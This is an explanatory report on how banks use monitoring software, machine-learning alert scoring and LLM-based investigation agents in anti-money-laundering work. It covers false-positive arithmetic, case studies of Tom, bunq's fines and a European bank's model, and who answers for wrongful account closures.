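# Algorithms and human reviewers in bank compliance: how accounts come to be closed, and who answers for mistakes

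## From a flagged transaction to a closed account

Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime as lawful money, typically by passing the money through a series of accounts, companies and purchases until its source is hard to trace. Much of this money passes through banks, and governments require banks to help catch it. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 (BSA) and the Patriot Act of 2001. A bank must know who its customers are, monitor their transactions, and report activity that looks criminal to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. British and European banks have similar duties.

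Large banks handle too many payments for staff to check them all, so they use software to flag customers and transactions that look suspicious, and staff review the flags. Most reviews lead to no action, but some end with the bank closing the customer's account. A bank can mistakenly drop a customer who did nothing wrong or keep one who is laundering money. Either mistake may be the fault of the software, the person who reviewed its output or whoever wrote the bank's policy, and it is hard for the customer to find out which.

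The FFIEC, the council through which US federal bank regulators coordinate, lists what a bank must report in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of its manual for bank examiners. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime, on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve laundering or other illegal activity, or that the customer designed them to evade the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). It must also file if the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for that customer, and it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is a job for law enforcement.

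Banks have good reason to err towards reporting. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (Weber, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) argued that banks over-report because missing a launderer costs them so much more than suspecting an innocent customer, and cited the $530 million fine against the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that year. American law also shields banks from civil liability for filing a SAR. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the magazine of the American Bankers Association, financial institutions filed about 2.75 million SARs in 2019 and 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024, with banks and other depository institutions filing 2.6 million of the 2024 total.

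### The steps in between

The pipeline begins when a customer applies for an account. The bank collects the customer's identity, line of work and reasons for wanting the account. Software checks the names against watchlists and combines the answers into a risk score, a number that expresses how suspicious a customer, transaction or alert looks. A high score or a name match typically brings in a member of staff, who may ask for more documents. The bank then passes the customer's risk rating and a profile of expected activity to its monitoring system. The rating alone is a weak signal. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry advocacy group, reports survey answers from 19 large banks. They had about 2.36 million "high risk" customers in 2017 and filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of them.

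Once the account is open, monitoring software checks its transactions. Much of this software applies fixed rules. A rule might flag cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, just below the level at which banks must routinely report cash transactions, or a series of $3,000 deposits totaling $30,000 within 15 days. Adaptive systems compare an account's activity with its own history or with that of similar customers. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), a review of research published between 2020 and 2024, still described replacing rules with machine learning as more of an aspiration than a reality.

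People choose the rules and thresholds. Changes generally need approval from senior management or the BSA officer, the executive responsible for compliance with the Act, and independent testers are supposed to validate the system. The people who make these decisions have more influence than anyone else over how many customers the bank flags, but they don't look at individual customers when making them. A low threshold produces more alerts than analysts can handle, but raising it too far lets launderers go undetected. Under the FFIEC's procedures for examiners, a bank should not tailor the number of alerts solely to the staff it has.

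When a transaction matches a rule, the system produces an alert, which flags the activity for review. Watchlist matches, news feeds, employees and police inquiries can also lead to an alert. Each alert identifies the account and the activity that triggered it, sometimes with a risk score. At this point, it means only that something is unusual. The FFIEC gives the sale of a house, an inheritance and a gift as examples of lawful events that can trigger an alert.

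The alert then goes to an analyst for what banks call first-level review. The analyst is one of the reviewers, the people in the pipeline who can change what the software proposes. The analyst checks the customer's profile and recent transactions and decides whether the alert points to a real risk or is a false positive (an alert against a customer who did nothing wrong). The software vendor Sanction Scanner puts this review at five to ten minutes in its *AML Alert Investigation Workflow* (AML stands for anti-money laundering), a figure best read as a rule of thumb. Analysts rely on rough warning signs, such as round numbers, risky countries, political office, or a story that does not add up. Weber and colleagues invented a case in which a $9,500 transaction falls just short of a $10,000 rule. The account belongs to a US senator and has received money from the Bahamas, as well as $4,000 from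 a company that the analyst cannot find in a quick web search. The analyst passes the account on. Weber and colleagues call the suspicion obvious, and perhaps it is, but each fact could have an innocent explanation and nobody has asked the senator for one.

An alert that is not dismissed becomes a case and goes to a more experienced analyst for second-level review. The analyst gathers the account history, the due-diligence file and outside research, then recommends for or against a SAR. The vendor estimates that this stage takes two to eight hours. The only official figure covers a narrower task. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice estimating the paperwork burden of SARs, FinCEN allowed an average of 20 minutes for considering whether a case merits a new SAR. It acknowledged that it lacked the data to estimate the cost of the earlier stages, in which analysts sort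 alerts and build cases. There is therefore little public evidence on how long bank staff spend reviewing a customer before the bank decides the customer is suspicious.

The case file goes to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee. According to *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda, 2021), the BSA officer's view prevails if business staff who know the customer think a SAR is unnecessary. This protects the decision from commercial pressure, but it also means that an employee who has dealt with the customer for years can be overruled by someone who knows the customer from a file. The FFIEC calls the decision an "inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to look mainly at whether the bank has a sound process. Until recently, the FFIEC also told banks in its manual to document decisions not to file. According to KPMG's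 *FinCEN FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reporting*, regulators clarified in October 2025 that the law does not require such a record. This saves work, but it may leave less information for anyone who later wants to know why a bank did not report a launderer.

If the bank files a SAR, the report goes to FinCEN, and no one at the bank may tell the people involved that they have been reported. If the bank has not filed one, it must keep that confidential too. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) gives the usual reason for the secrecy: a person who learns of a report may destroy evidence, move the money or flee. The secrecy applies to the report itself, but banks have tended to extend it to everything connected with the report, which is why regulators issued FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*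 (2026).

The last step is closing the account. Managers or a compliance committee decide under the bank's own criteria, either case by case or through a standing rule that software can apply to whole batches of accounts. The system then generates a letter. By this stage, little of what the analysts learned accompanies the decision. The branch receives a notice, and the customer typically receives a date and a stock phrase about the account no longer fitting the bank's strategy.

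### Dismissing, reporting and closing

People often use "flagged" for any of three different decisions about a customer. Dismissing an alert ends the review of that alert with no action against the customer, who never learns of it and may set off another alert next month. A bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it has a suspicion it must report, and it closes an account when it no longer wants the customer, for whatever reason.

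Filing a SAR and closing an account call for different amounts of certainty. Federal regulations set a low threshold for reporting, and a SAR only passes information to investigators who can look further, while closure harms the customer immediately. A SAR does not by itself require closure, and the FFIEC leaves that choice to the bank's own standards. Sometimes the police want the account kept open so they can watch it, and the bank should then ask them for a written request stating the purpose and duration. A bank can also close an account without ever filing a SAR.

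In practice, the decision to report a customer affects the decision to close the account. FinCEN long suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity again about every three months, and examiners expect a bank to have criteria for closing accounts with repeated suspicious activity reports (SARs). Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* says that several SARs on one customer often created an expectation that the bank would end the relationship, which may have led banks to close the accounts of restaurants, convenience stores and hairdressers. Some banks closed accounts automatically after two SARs.

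Suppose a hair salon deposits its takings in small amounts of cash. The pattern resembles structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold, and an analyst who cannot rule that out recommends a SAR. The owner doesn't know about the report and keeps making the same kind of deposits. Three months later the bank files a second SAR and closes the account under a two-SAR rule, although the only new information is that the deposits have continued. A person decided to file each SAR, but nobody considered whether the bank should keep the customer.

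Regulators have since loosened one part of this. Answers published jointly by the NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, and the other agencies allow a bank to rely on its ordinary risk-based monitoring after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). That removes some of the pressure to file repeat SARs, but a bank can still count them.

Closures of this kind are semi-automated decisions, in which software selects, scores or recommends and a person formally decides. The person's contribution varies a great deal, and it matters under European law, where the test is whether the person could change the outcome and actually examined the case.

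### Tom

In *AML and UDAAP*, Reimann (2022) uses an invented customer called Tom to trace the steps from a flag to a closure letter. Kathryn Reimann is a former chief compliance officer of Citibank who advises a compliance software company. Her example is evidence of what an insider finds plausible, but not of how often such things happen.

Tom has banked with XYZ Bank for 25 years without a complaint on either side. His step-brother, who lives in another state and has the same last name, has just been convicted of fraud. The two see each other only at weddings and funerals. Several years ago, at their father's request, Tom lent his step-brother a sum that was large for Tom's account, and the step-brother repaid it.

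XYZ Bank feeds news reports into its monitoring system, and a report about the step-brother sets off an alert. A further review finds the old loan and its repayment, which look unusual beside Tom's ordinary transactions. The bank marks Tom's account "high risk" and notifies him and his branch that his accounts no longer fit the bank's strategy and will close in 30 days. The branch manager has known Tom for years and sympathises, but says he can't change the decision. Tom files a complaint and ten days later receives a form letter that repeats the wording of the notice.

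It is hard to find a step at which somebody behaved badly. Reimann calls the use of news feeds prudent, and she grants that a blanket policy of closing high-risk accounts looks reasonable and efficient to the committee that adopts it. But the alert raises only a possible connection. The review confirms the connection, since Tom did send the man money, but leaves open whether it matters. The "high risk" label omits that uncertainty, and the bank's policy is to close accounts with that label. The story of a family loan would have cleared Tom, but only he could have supplied it. He no longer remembers the loan, and no one asks him about the payments, though the question might have reminded him.

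The complaint fails for a related reason. Banks restrict access to their anti-money-laundering files to keep SARs secret, so the staff who handle complaints may be unable to see why the account was closed. Reimann does not state whether XYZ Bank filed a SAR on Tom, and for him it makes no difference. She recommends that the two departments work together under controls and check whether the bank ever asked for the customer's explanation. She also recommends that the bank allow limited use of the account during the review, such as cash withdrawals and utility payments. Reimann adds that a disproportionate number of the bank's closure letters went to Spanish-speaking customers in poorer postal districts. That pattern does not look defensible, even if each closure might, and no review of a single file would reveal it.

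Butler (2026), in *De-banking in the US*, also sees a weakness at the same stage. She argues that an alert should start an investigation, and that the customer should have a chance to respond before the bank decides. She also wants the bank to consider milder measures first, such as transaction limits or closer monitoring, and reports that these steps are often missing. Trew (2024), in *Closing the book on account closures*, written for the American Bankers Association, defends the banks against press stories about baffled customers, saying that involuntary closures are rare, that no bank takes them lightly, and that banks may be unable to give customers all the information they want.

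### Why most alerts are false

Even when banks close few accounts, a sizeable share of those closures can be mistakes, for reasons that have little to do with careless staff. The following invented example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its monitoring software flags 80% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else. This produces 800 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, because 999,000 of the customers are innocent. About 93% of all alerts are therefore false. Reviewers then uphold 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

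| | Launderers | Innocent customers | Share who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| Flagged by the software | 800 | 9,990 | about 93% |
| Upheld by reviewers | 720 | about 500 | about 41% |

If the bank closes every account whose alert its reviewers uphold, about two in five of the closed accounts belong to innocent customers. Only one innocent customer in 2,000 loses an account this way, so the association is still right that such closures are rare. The bank also keeps 280 launderers as customers. The software never flagged 200 of them, and reviewers dismissed the alerts on the other 80.

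The result follows from the base rate, the share of launderers among all customers. If ten times as many customers laundered money and nothing else changed, only 55% of alerts would be false. Weber and colleagues reported that expert analysts using network analysis on private bank data could cut false positives by 20 to 30%, but even removing 30% of the false alerts in the example would leave about 90% of the remaining alerts false.

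Small changes in the reviewers' accuracy matter more. If they uphold 10% of the false alerts instead of 5%, the innocent share of upheld cases rises from 41% to 58%. Reviewers with a backlog could plausibly slip that far, especially given automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The bank might not notice. If each alert counts as a proposal to act, the reviewers in the original example have an override rate (the share of the software's proposals that they reverse) of about 89%. A manager could reasonably take that as proof of independent judgment, even though two in five of the upheld findings would be wrong.

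The 93% is close to the common industry claim that 90% or more of alerts are false, but the evidence for that claim is poor. The best available is the Bank Policy Institute survey, whose nineteen banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs. That is one SAR for every 25 alerts, which would suggest that 96% of alerts led nowhere. But several alerts can feed into a single SAR. If three did so on average, 12% of alerts would have contributed to one, and the "false" share would drop to 88%. FinCEN also pointed out that the alerts in the survey concerned only money laundering, while the SARs also covered fraud, which would raise the estimate. The data are nine years old and come from an organisation that was arguing that the reporting system wastes effort. The other figure in circulation, which Weber and colleagues repeated, is that 5% of reviewed transactions become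 SARs. It comes from a Reuters survey that asked executives at large companies for their estimates.

A deeper problem with all such figures is that they count reports, not crimes. An alert that ends without a SAR may have involved money laundering, and a customer with three SARs may be innocent. Banks seldom find out. Among the surveyed banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. A report may still be useful when the bank hears nothing from the police. According to the ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution over two years had a related BSA filing. But without feedback, the bank cannot check its own judgment, and a "false positive" in its records usually means only that an analyst dismissed the alert. The same records are the natural data for training a model to score new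 alerts, and Weber and colleagues planned their own learning task this way, with SARs and escalated alerts as the labels. A model trained on such labels learns what earlier reviewers found suspicious, including their mistakes.

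## A bank whose model dismisses some of its own alerts

In 2018 a European bank began building a model to sort its anti-money-laundering alerts, because its analysts were spending most of their time on false positives. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, studied the project from inside the bank, which they do not name. Between August 2020 and August 2021, Gerlings conducted 23 interviews with developers, model validators, analysts and risk managers. She also sat in on daily meetings and read emails and chat messages. Constantiou came to the material afterwards, as an outsider who might notice patterns Gerlings was too close to see. The study is good evidence of how staff at one bank worked with a model and what worried them, but it can't show how accurate the model was because it reports no error rate.

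The bank kept its existing rules and ran every transaction through 70 to 100 of them. Only a match produced an alert. The model then scored alerts from some of the less complex rules from 1 to 100, according to how unusual each looked. Because the model runs after the rules, it can remove or reorder alerts but cannot add any, so a launderer whose transactions match no rule stays undetected however good the model is.

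The model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the payment exceeds €5,000 and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. Software builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and a random selection of the available facts, so that the trees make different mistakes. It then combines their results into a score. If 12 trees out of 100 classify an alert as suspicious, the score might be 12. A person can follow one tree, but nobody can read several hundred and explain in a sentence why the score was 12 and not 30.

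The bank tested two uses for the scores. In the first, automatic dismissal, the software dismissed the lowest-scoring alerts, within a level of risk the bank had agreed to accept. Analysts never saw these alerts, and their workload fell by about 20%. A dedicated team checked the dismissals. In the second, priority scoring, the software dismissed nothing. Capacity planners, the senior specialists who share out alerts among analysts, used the scores to send out the most suspicious alerts first, so that any SAR would reach the authorities sooner. The analysts could see whether the model rated an alert low, medium or high.

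These were trials, and they are now five or six years old. Banks disclose little about how they monitor customers, partly because criminals could use the information, so it is hard to tell how many let software dismiss alerts unread today. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, write that machine learning was first used to prioritise alerts from existing rules and later, in mature systems, began to rank transactions by itself. They still call rule-based monitoring the operational default. They describe a trend without counting banks, but their account suggests that using a model to screen alerts from a set of rules is not yet obsolete, even if some banks have moved on to AI agents that investigate alerts.

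### What staff wanted explained

Analysts who dismissed an alert wrote a comment giving the reason, while an automatic dismissal left only a score. Most of the time this bothered nobody. Gerlings and Constantiou found no distrust of the model among analysts or planners, possibly because it removed tedious work and didn't change the rest of their work. The developers meant the model to be invisible to analysts. One data scientist said it didn't really matter whether analysts understood it, although the analysts had repeatedly asked to know more about it.

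Problems began when someone reopened an alert that the model had dismissed. Auditors and financial supervisors pick out individual customers and can ask for the reasoning behind a single alert. Second-level analysts, who review several alerts on one customer together, may find that the software has already dismissed one of them. The developers had a dashboard of performance statistics covering thousands of alerts, but it did not explain why the model had dismissed a particular one. An analyst wanted to know where the customer lived, which shops he used and what his usual pattern was, and suspected that the model considered only the transactions. A data scientist doubted that anyone could say why the model had dismissed some alerts and not others.

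Analysts needed an explanation sooner with priority scoring, because they saw the rating while deciding. One admitted that a high priority "influences me quite a bit". Another thought a low rating might help some colleagues and bias others. A planner did not know what the scores meant and worried that analysts would waste time puzzling over the high ones, but a planner also objected to losing them. These are people's impressions of their own behaviour, and measuring the influence requires experiments on whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

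Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that the right explanation depends on who has to answer for the decision. For automatic dismissals, they hold developers and data scientists responsible, who can use technical tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each fact about a case raised or lowered its score. For priority scoring, the analyst is responsible and needs reasons in the terms analysts use at work. If the bank cannot supply such reasons, it could hide the score from the analyst. This advice is sensible, but they offer it as a proposal and call for further research to test it.

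This division of responsibility was awkward. The development team included monitoring specialists as well as data scientists, so it knew something about laundering, but it answered for the model's decisions to dismiss alerts about customers whose files nobody had opened. The analysts, who do open files, neither saw those dismissals nor were responsible for them. Gerlings and Constantiou call the responsible staff "liable", though they are describing accountability inside the bank. A supervisor who finds a missed launderer will hold the bank responsible, whichever team answers for the mistake internally.

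### What the threshold decides

A score has no effect until someone sets the threshold below which the software dismisses an alert. At the bank in the study, a senior manager who owned the model, a risk committee and the departments involved agreed how much risk to accept. Their decision also determined which customers a person would review. No one reviews a customer whose transactions match no rule. A customer who matches a simple rule but scores below the threshold is reviewed only if the checking team happens to pick that alert. An analyst reviews everyone else and, with priority scoring, sees a rating for each.

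The invented bank of the previous section had 800 alerts about launderers and 9,990 about innocent customers. Suppose it adds a model that ranks alerts well but not perfectly and dismisses the lowest-scoring ones, while reviewers handle the rest as accurately as before. If the model dismisses the lowest-scoring fifth, it dismisses 20 alerts about launderers and 2,138 about innocent customers. If it dismisses the lowest two-fifths, it dismisses 100 alerts about launderers.

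| Dismissed automatically | Alerts left for reviewers | Launderers upheld | Innocent customers upheld | Launderers dismissed, by software or reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,790 | 720 | about 500 | 80 |
| Lowest fifth | 8,632 | 702 | about 393 | 98 |
| Lowest two-fifths | 6,474 | 630 | about 289 | 170 |

Dismissing the lowest fifth of alerts lets 18 more launderers through and spares about 107 innocent customers a wrong finding. Automatic dismissal can therefore protect customers as well as save money, although the real benefit is probably smaller, since reviewers presumably make fewer mistakes on the alerts that look most harmless. Dismissing the next fifth too spares about as many more innocent customers but lets another 72 launderers through. The analysts would notice little difference in the quality of their work, because even after the first cut, 91% of the alerts they receive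 are false.

How many alerts the model should dismiss depends on how the bank weighs missing a launderer against wronging a customer and using an analyst's time. Analysts' time is by far the easiest of these to measure. A data scientist at the bank in the study told Gerlings that the bank was focusing on reducing volume for the moment. Nahimana and Gaba treat the number of cases that staff can investigate as the constraint that determines the whole design.

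Nahimana and Gaba's test shows how much laundering a strict threshold can miss. They used 9.5 million computer-generated transactions, of which about one in a thousand was laundering, and set the threshold so that roughly 90% of alerts would be correct. In a test period of 1.43 million transactions, one of their models raised 72 alerts, and 64 were correct. But if laundering was as common in that period as in the data overall, about 1,400 transactions were laundering, and the model missed about 95% of them. Artificial data cannot predict a real bank's results, and no rules screened the transactions before this model scored them. But any bank that sets a cut-off on a score faces the same trade-off between false alerts and missed laundering.

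### Past decisions as training data

A model like this one needs past cases labeled as suspicious or harmless. The labels a bank has in large numbers come from its own reviewers' suspicious activity reports (SARs) and dismissals, which include mistakes. Better labels are hard to get. Nahimana and Gaba describe confirmed reports as scarce and months late, and say that some filings are themselves mistakes.

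Gerlings and Constantiou do not state which records their bank used, but they defend training on reports. Since a bank's duty is only to report suspicion, a model that predicts what reviewers would report is arguably predicting the right thing. This defence describes the legal duty fairly but does not address the reviewers' mistakes.

Suppose reviewers have for years dismissed alerts about students who receive several small transfers and send the total on, assuming they are flatmates sharing the rent. The reviewers are usually right, but a few of the students are passing on money for a laundering ring. The bank's records contain only dismissals for these alerts, so the model gives the next one a low score and the software dismisses it. Before the bank had a model, an analyst might eventually have questioned why one student was collecting rent from eleven people, but now no analyst receives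 the alert. When the bank retrains the model, it may even add the automatic dismissals to the data as further examples of innocent activity, so that the model is trained partly on the results of its own scores.

Errors against innocent customers persist in the same way. The hair salon in the previous section was the subject of two SARs because nobody could rule out an illegal reason for its cash deposits. A model trained on such reports would give the next salon a high score. The planner would send that alert out early, and the analyst would open it knowing that the software had ranked it as urgent. If the analyst files a SAR, the bank's records contain one more suspicious salon, and the pattern grows stronger even though nobody has established that any salon laundered money. One planner told Gerlings that alerts from rules that produce many SARs should go ahead of those from rules that produce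 none. This is a reasonable use of scarce time, but it relies on the same SAR records.

A bank can weaken this loop by keeping automatic dismissals out of the training data and by sending a random selection of them to reviewers who cannot see the score. The reviewers then judge alerts that people would otherwise never read. This does not help much if they still accept the explanation about the flatmates.

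### Checking the dismissals

The bank's checking team was meant to catch the model's mistakes, but Gerlings and Constantiou do not report how many dismissals the team examined or how many errors it found. Even if such a team finds no errors, the model may still be making some.

Suppose a team checks 300 automatic dismissals, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%, which statisticians call the upper 95% bound, but it cannot rule out a rate close to 1%. A common shortcut to the same bound is to divide three by the size of the error-free sample, here 3/300. If the software dismissed 10,000 alerts, about 100 of them could be cases that someone should have investigated.

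The team would have to examine 3,000 dismissals without finding an error to bring the bound down to 0.1%, or 10 missed cases in 10,000. That would take much of the time the model was supposed to save. One error among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

In the invented bank, the software dismissed 2,158 alerts, 20 of which concerned launderers. A random check of 300 would miss all 20 about one time in twenty, even if the checkers recognised every launderer they saw. Checkers with the same blind spot as the model would miss more, and a larger sample would not reveal that blind spot.

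To judge its model's error rate, a bank has to compare the model with its reviewers on the same alerts, because reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts too. Before this bank had a model, its reviewers wrongly dismissed 80 alerts out of about 9,570 dismissals. Their error rate of 0.8% is close to the software's 0.9%, but it covers alerts of every score, about one in 13 of which concerned a launderer. The software dismissed only the lowest-scoring fifth. On those alerts, the reviewers would have missed two launderers, while the software missed 20.

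### bunq and the Dutch central bank

The online bank bunq has had two disputes with its supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank. One was about bunq's use of data to decide what to expect of a customer, and the other was about how it handled alerts.

The central bank wanted bunq to question every new customer explicitly, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. bunq instead gave each customer a "regular user profile", which assumed, for instance, an age between 18 and 60, no more than 150 payments a month and a balance of up to €10,000. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains that bunq used customer data and artificial intelligence to create the profile, and that the great majority of its customers fitted it. The central bank objected that giving everyone the same profile did not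 reveal what a particular customer wanted the account for. In 2019 it ordered bunq to change its methods.

bunq went to court, which banks rarely do against their supervisor. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic regulation, held that a bank must establish the purpose of the relationship but that the law does not prescribe how. bunq could rely on its profile and monitor transactions against it.

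bunq (2022) celebrated the judgment as a victory for modern technology over an antiquated strategy. The victory was partial. The tribunal upheld the findings that bunq had not properly investigated where customers' money came from and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists a further breach, of the duty to identify the person who ultimately owns or controls a business customer, and acknowledges that the tribunal found other accusations insufficiently substantiated. The judgment gives banks some freedom to choose a statistical method. It does not establish that bunq's method catches launderers.

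A customer named De Winter later challenged bunq over its software's role in an investigation of him. According to Computable, the judge held that an employee, not the system, had decided to start the investigation. People had also carried out the later steps, including blocking his accounts, which they did too early. De Winter was convinced that bunq used algorithms to classify customers by risk, and planned to appeal to get access to their logic. He and the judge could both be right, because an employee may freely decide to investigate a customer whom a score has put at the top of the list.

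In the later dispute, the central bank focused on what people did after the software raised an alert. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) reports the resulting €2.6 million fine for failures between January 2021 and May 2022 in the files of four customers. bunq had classified all four as high risk.

DNB's full decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), gives the details. One of the four was a flower trader with customers in Russia and Belarus, for whom bunq expected transactions of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. The account set off many alerts, and within months bunq asked the trader about its business. An analyst noted from the reply that the trader now expected a turnover of €1.5 million a month, and proposed clearing the account because everything was "fully documented". One Russian company paid in almost €4 million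 over eight months. The system raised alerts on 66 of its payments, and for 57 of them, worth more than €3.5 million, the central bank found no visible assessment. For two others, an analyst had noted that the customer used the account for ordinary expenses such as telephone bills and salaries, although both payments were incoming.

The software failed to flag some transactions that the central bank considered conspicuous, but it had raised plenty of alerts, some because a transaction exceeded a machine-learning model's threshold. The central bank mainly complained that staff dismissed alerts without reasons, or with reasons that nobody could follow, and that they usually looked at a single payment rather than the customer as a whole. It also found bunq's choice of which transactions to report too arbitrary. Automatic dismissal would probably have been less arbitrary, since a model applies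 the same threshold to every alert, but a score alone would hardly have satisfied a supervisor asking for reasons.

The fine does not establish that the trader laundered money. Large round payments can look suspicious, but the central bank, DNB, accepted that they are common in the flower trade, where Russian and East European buyers often pay in advance. It still expected bunq to check them. DNB also allowed that staff might have assessed some alerts without recording it. Its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), which rejected bunq's objection, records that bunq submitted new material on how it had assessed alerts and argued that poor record-keeping does not in itself breach the duty to monitor customers. An American bank might have had more success with that argument, at least for decisions not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which US regulators say banks need not document.

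bunq also complained that the central bank had picked unrepresentative files. As a point about statistics, this is correct. The central bank began with 26 high-risk customers whose transactions already stood out, choosing the private ones with the help of its own outlier-detection model. It later examined ten more files and based the fine on four. Unlike a random sample, such a selection cannot show how often bunq's reviewers made mistakes. But the central bank was punishing breaches in particular files and did not need an error rate, and the law expects banks to monitor high-risk customers most closely. bunq appealed to the courts on 24 November 2025, and DNB still listed the case as open in its update of 18 December.

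## AI agents that investigate alerts

The model in the previous section gave each alert a score, and its developers could not always explain why it had dismissed a particular alert. Some newer systems also write out reasons. An AI agent, in this setting, is software that uses a language model to investigate an alert. It looks up records, compares them, writes up its findings and proposes an outcome. Two such agents drew attention in the autumn of 2026. Starling Bank's agent issues a decision within seconds, and the bank has not disclosed how much people check its decisions. Amalgamated Bank's agent makes recommendations that an analyst must confirm.

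### Starling and Amalgamated

The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the AI agent at Starling, a British online bank, receives an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, produces an audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. The agent runs inside the bank's own core banking system, so it does not have to wait for data from elsewhere. A review can end in dismissal, escalation or a suspicious activity report (SAR) to Britain's National Crime Agency. Starling has not disclosed how many alerts the agent handles, how many are false positives, how long investigations took before the agent, or whether the language model is Starling's own.

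The 17-second figure could therefore be consistent with different arrangements. If the agent dismisses only the plainly harmless alerts and passes the rest to analysts, it resembles automatic dismissal by score, with a written explanation added. If it can also decide to report a customer whose file nobody has read, software is making a judgment that American banks leave to a senior officer or a committee. Starling's chief customer and banking officer, Bernadette Smith, expects compliance to depend on agents working in milliseconds rather than on larger teams of analysts. That suggests the bank wants to use fewer people, but it doesn't show who checks the decisions now.

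Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling almost £29 million in 2024 for failings in its automated sanctions screening and for repeatedly opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept pace. It also had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems, according to The Paypers. These failings did not involve the new agent, but they make the lack of published test results more concerning.

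The agent at Amalgamated, a New York bank, comes from FIS, a large supplier of banking software. On 15 October, FIS (2026) announced that any US bank could now buy it. It uses Claude, a family of language models made by the AI company Anthropic, whose staff helped FIS build the agent. FIS promises that every output is a recommendation and that "no case can be closed without explicit analyst confirmation". Closing a case means ending an investigation, not ending the customer's relationship with the bank. Amalgamated's chief information and operations officer, Sean Searby, adds that the investigator remains accountable for the final decision. In its May announcement, Amalgamated Bank (2026) called the project a pilot and stressed the human judgment that customers and regulators expect.

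Under FIS's rule, the analyst makes the final decision, but FIS does not specify what the analyst must read before confirming a recommendation. The log shows the same confirmation whether the analyst opened every record or only glanced at the recommendation. Under European law, by contrast, it matters whether the person actually examined the case.

### How an agent handles an alert

Suppose an ice-cream shop's cash deposits triple in July and set off an alert. FIS's agent first looks at the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour, then gathers evidence. In an ordinary investigation, this would include the identity file, the account history, the other parties to the payments, device and login data, and earlier alerts. The agent finds the same rise in previous summers, recommends dismissing the alert, and writes a summary that links each statement to its source. The analyst accepts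 or rejects the recommendation, and the system logs it with the reasoning and the analyst's decision.

This would improve on some of the human work described in the last section. An agent would presumably have recorded an assessment of every alert on bunq's flower trader, and could have considered the alerts together.

But an agent that compares a customer's activity with expected behaviour can miss something unusual if the expectation is wrong. If an agent had taken as normal the €1.5 million a month that bunq's analyst accepted, its summary, complete with links to the records, would have reported nothing unusual about one Russian buyer paying the trader about €500,000 a month. FIS's agent looks up the expected pattern before it assembles the evidence, so a mistake in the customer's profile could affect the whole summary.

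### Evidence the agent never fetched

Analysts who collect the records themselves may notice a missing file, a system that returns nothing, or an odd payment they weren't looking for. When an agent collects the records and summarizes them, the analyst sees only what the agent selected. The links in the summary help the analyst check its statements, but they don't cover facts the agent never looked up.

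An agent might investigate a café owner whose deposits have doubled. It retrieves her transactions, her identity file and two earlier alerts, and writes that the bank has no business reason on file for the increase. The records it searched contain none, but a branch employee has noted in a system the agent cannot reach that she bought a second café in March. The analyst checks the links, finds every statement correct and confirms the recommendation to escalate. The same gap could help a launderer avoid detection if the missing record showed that he shared a phone with the owners of three accounts the bank had already reported.

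A fair comparison for the agent's search is with an analyst who has ten minutes for the alert. That analyst might not have looked for the branch note either, while an agent can search every connected system every time. A better search would not have helped Tom, the invented customer in the first section, because his bank already had the records and lacked only his explanation. A bank could reduce the danger by having the agent list the sources it searched, those that returned nothing and those it could not reach, so that analysts know where to look, and by letting analysts contact the customer before they decide.

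Handing the writing to an AI agent can also leave gaps in an investigation unnoticed. Analysts often find write-ups tedious, but it is difficult to explain why a payment is harmless without noticing that nobody knows who received it. A language model can write a fluent explanation even when that information is missing. People can write empty explanations too, as one of bunq's analysts did.

### Two minutes for a review

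Amalgamated expects the agent to cut first-level review time by more than 90%, second-level investigation time by about 98% and the time spent preparing the text of a SAR by more than 80%. The bank estimated these figures by comparing its current workflow with what the agent should be able to do. The Paypers (2026) notes that they are projections, not results from live use. When FIS announced the agent in May, it spoke of compressing investigations "from days to minutes".

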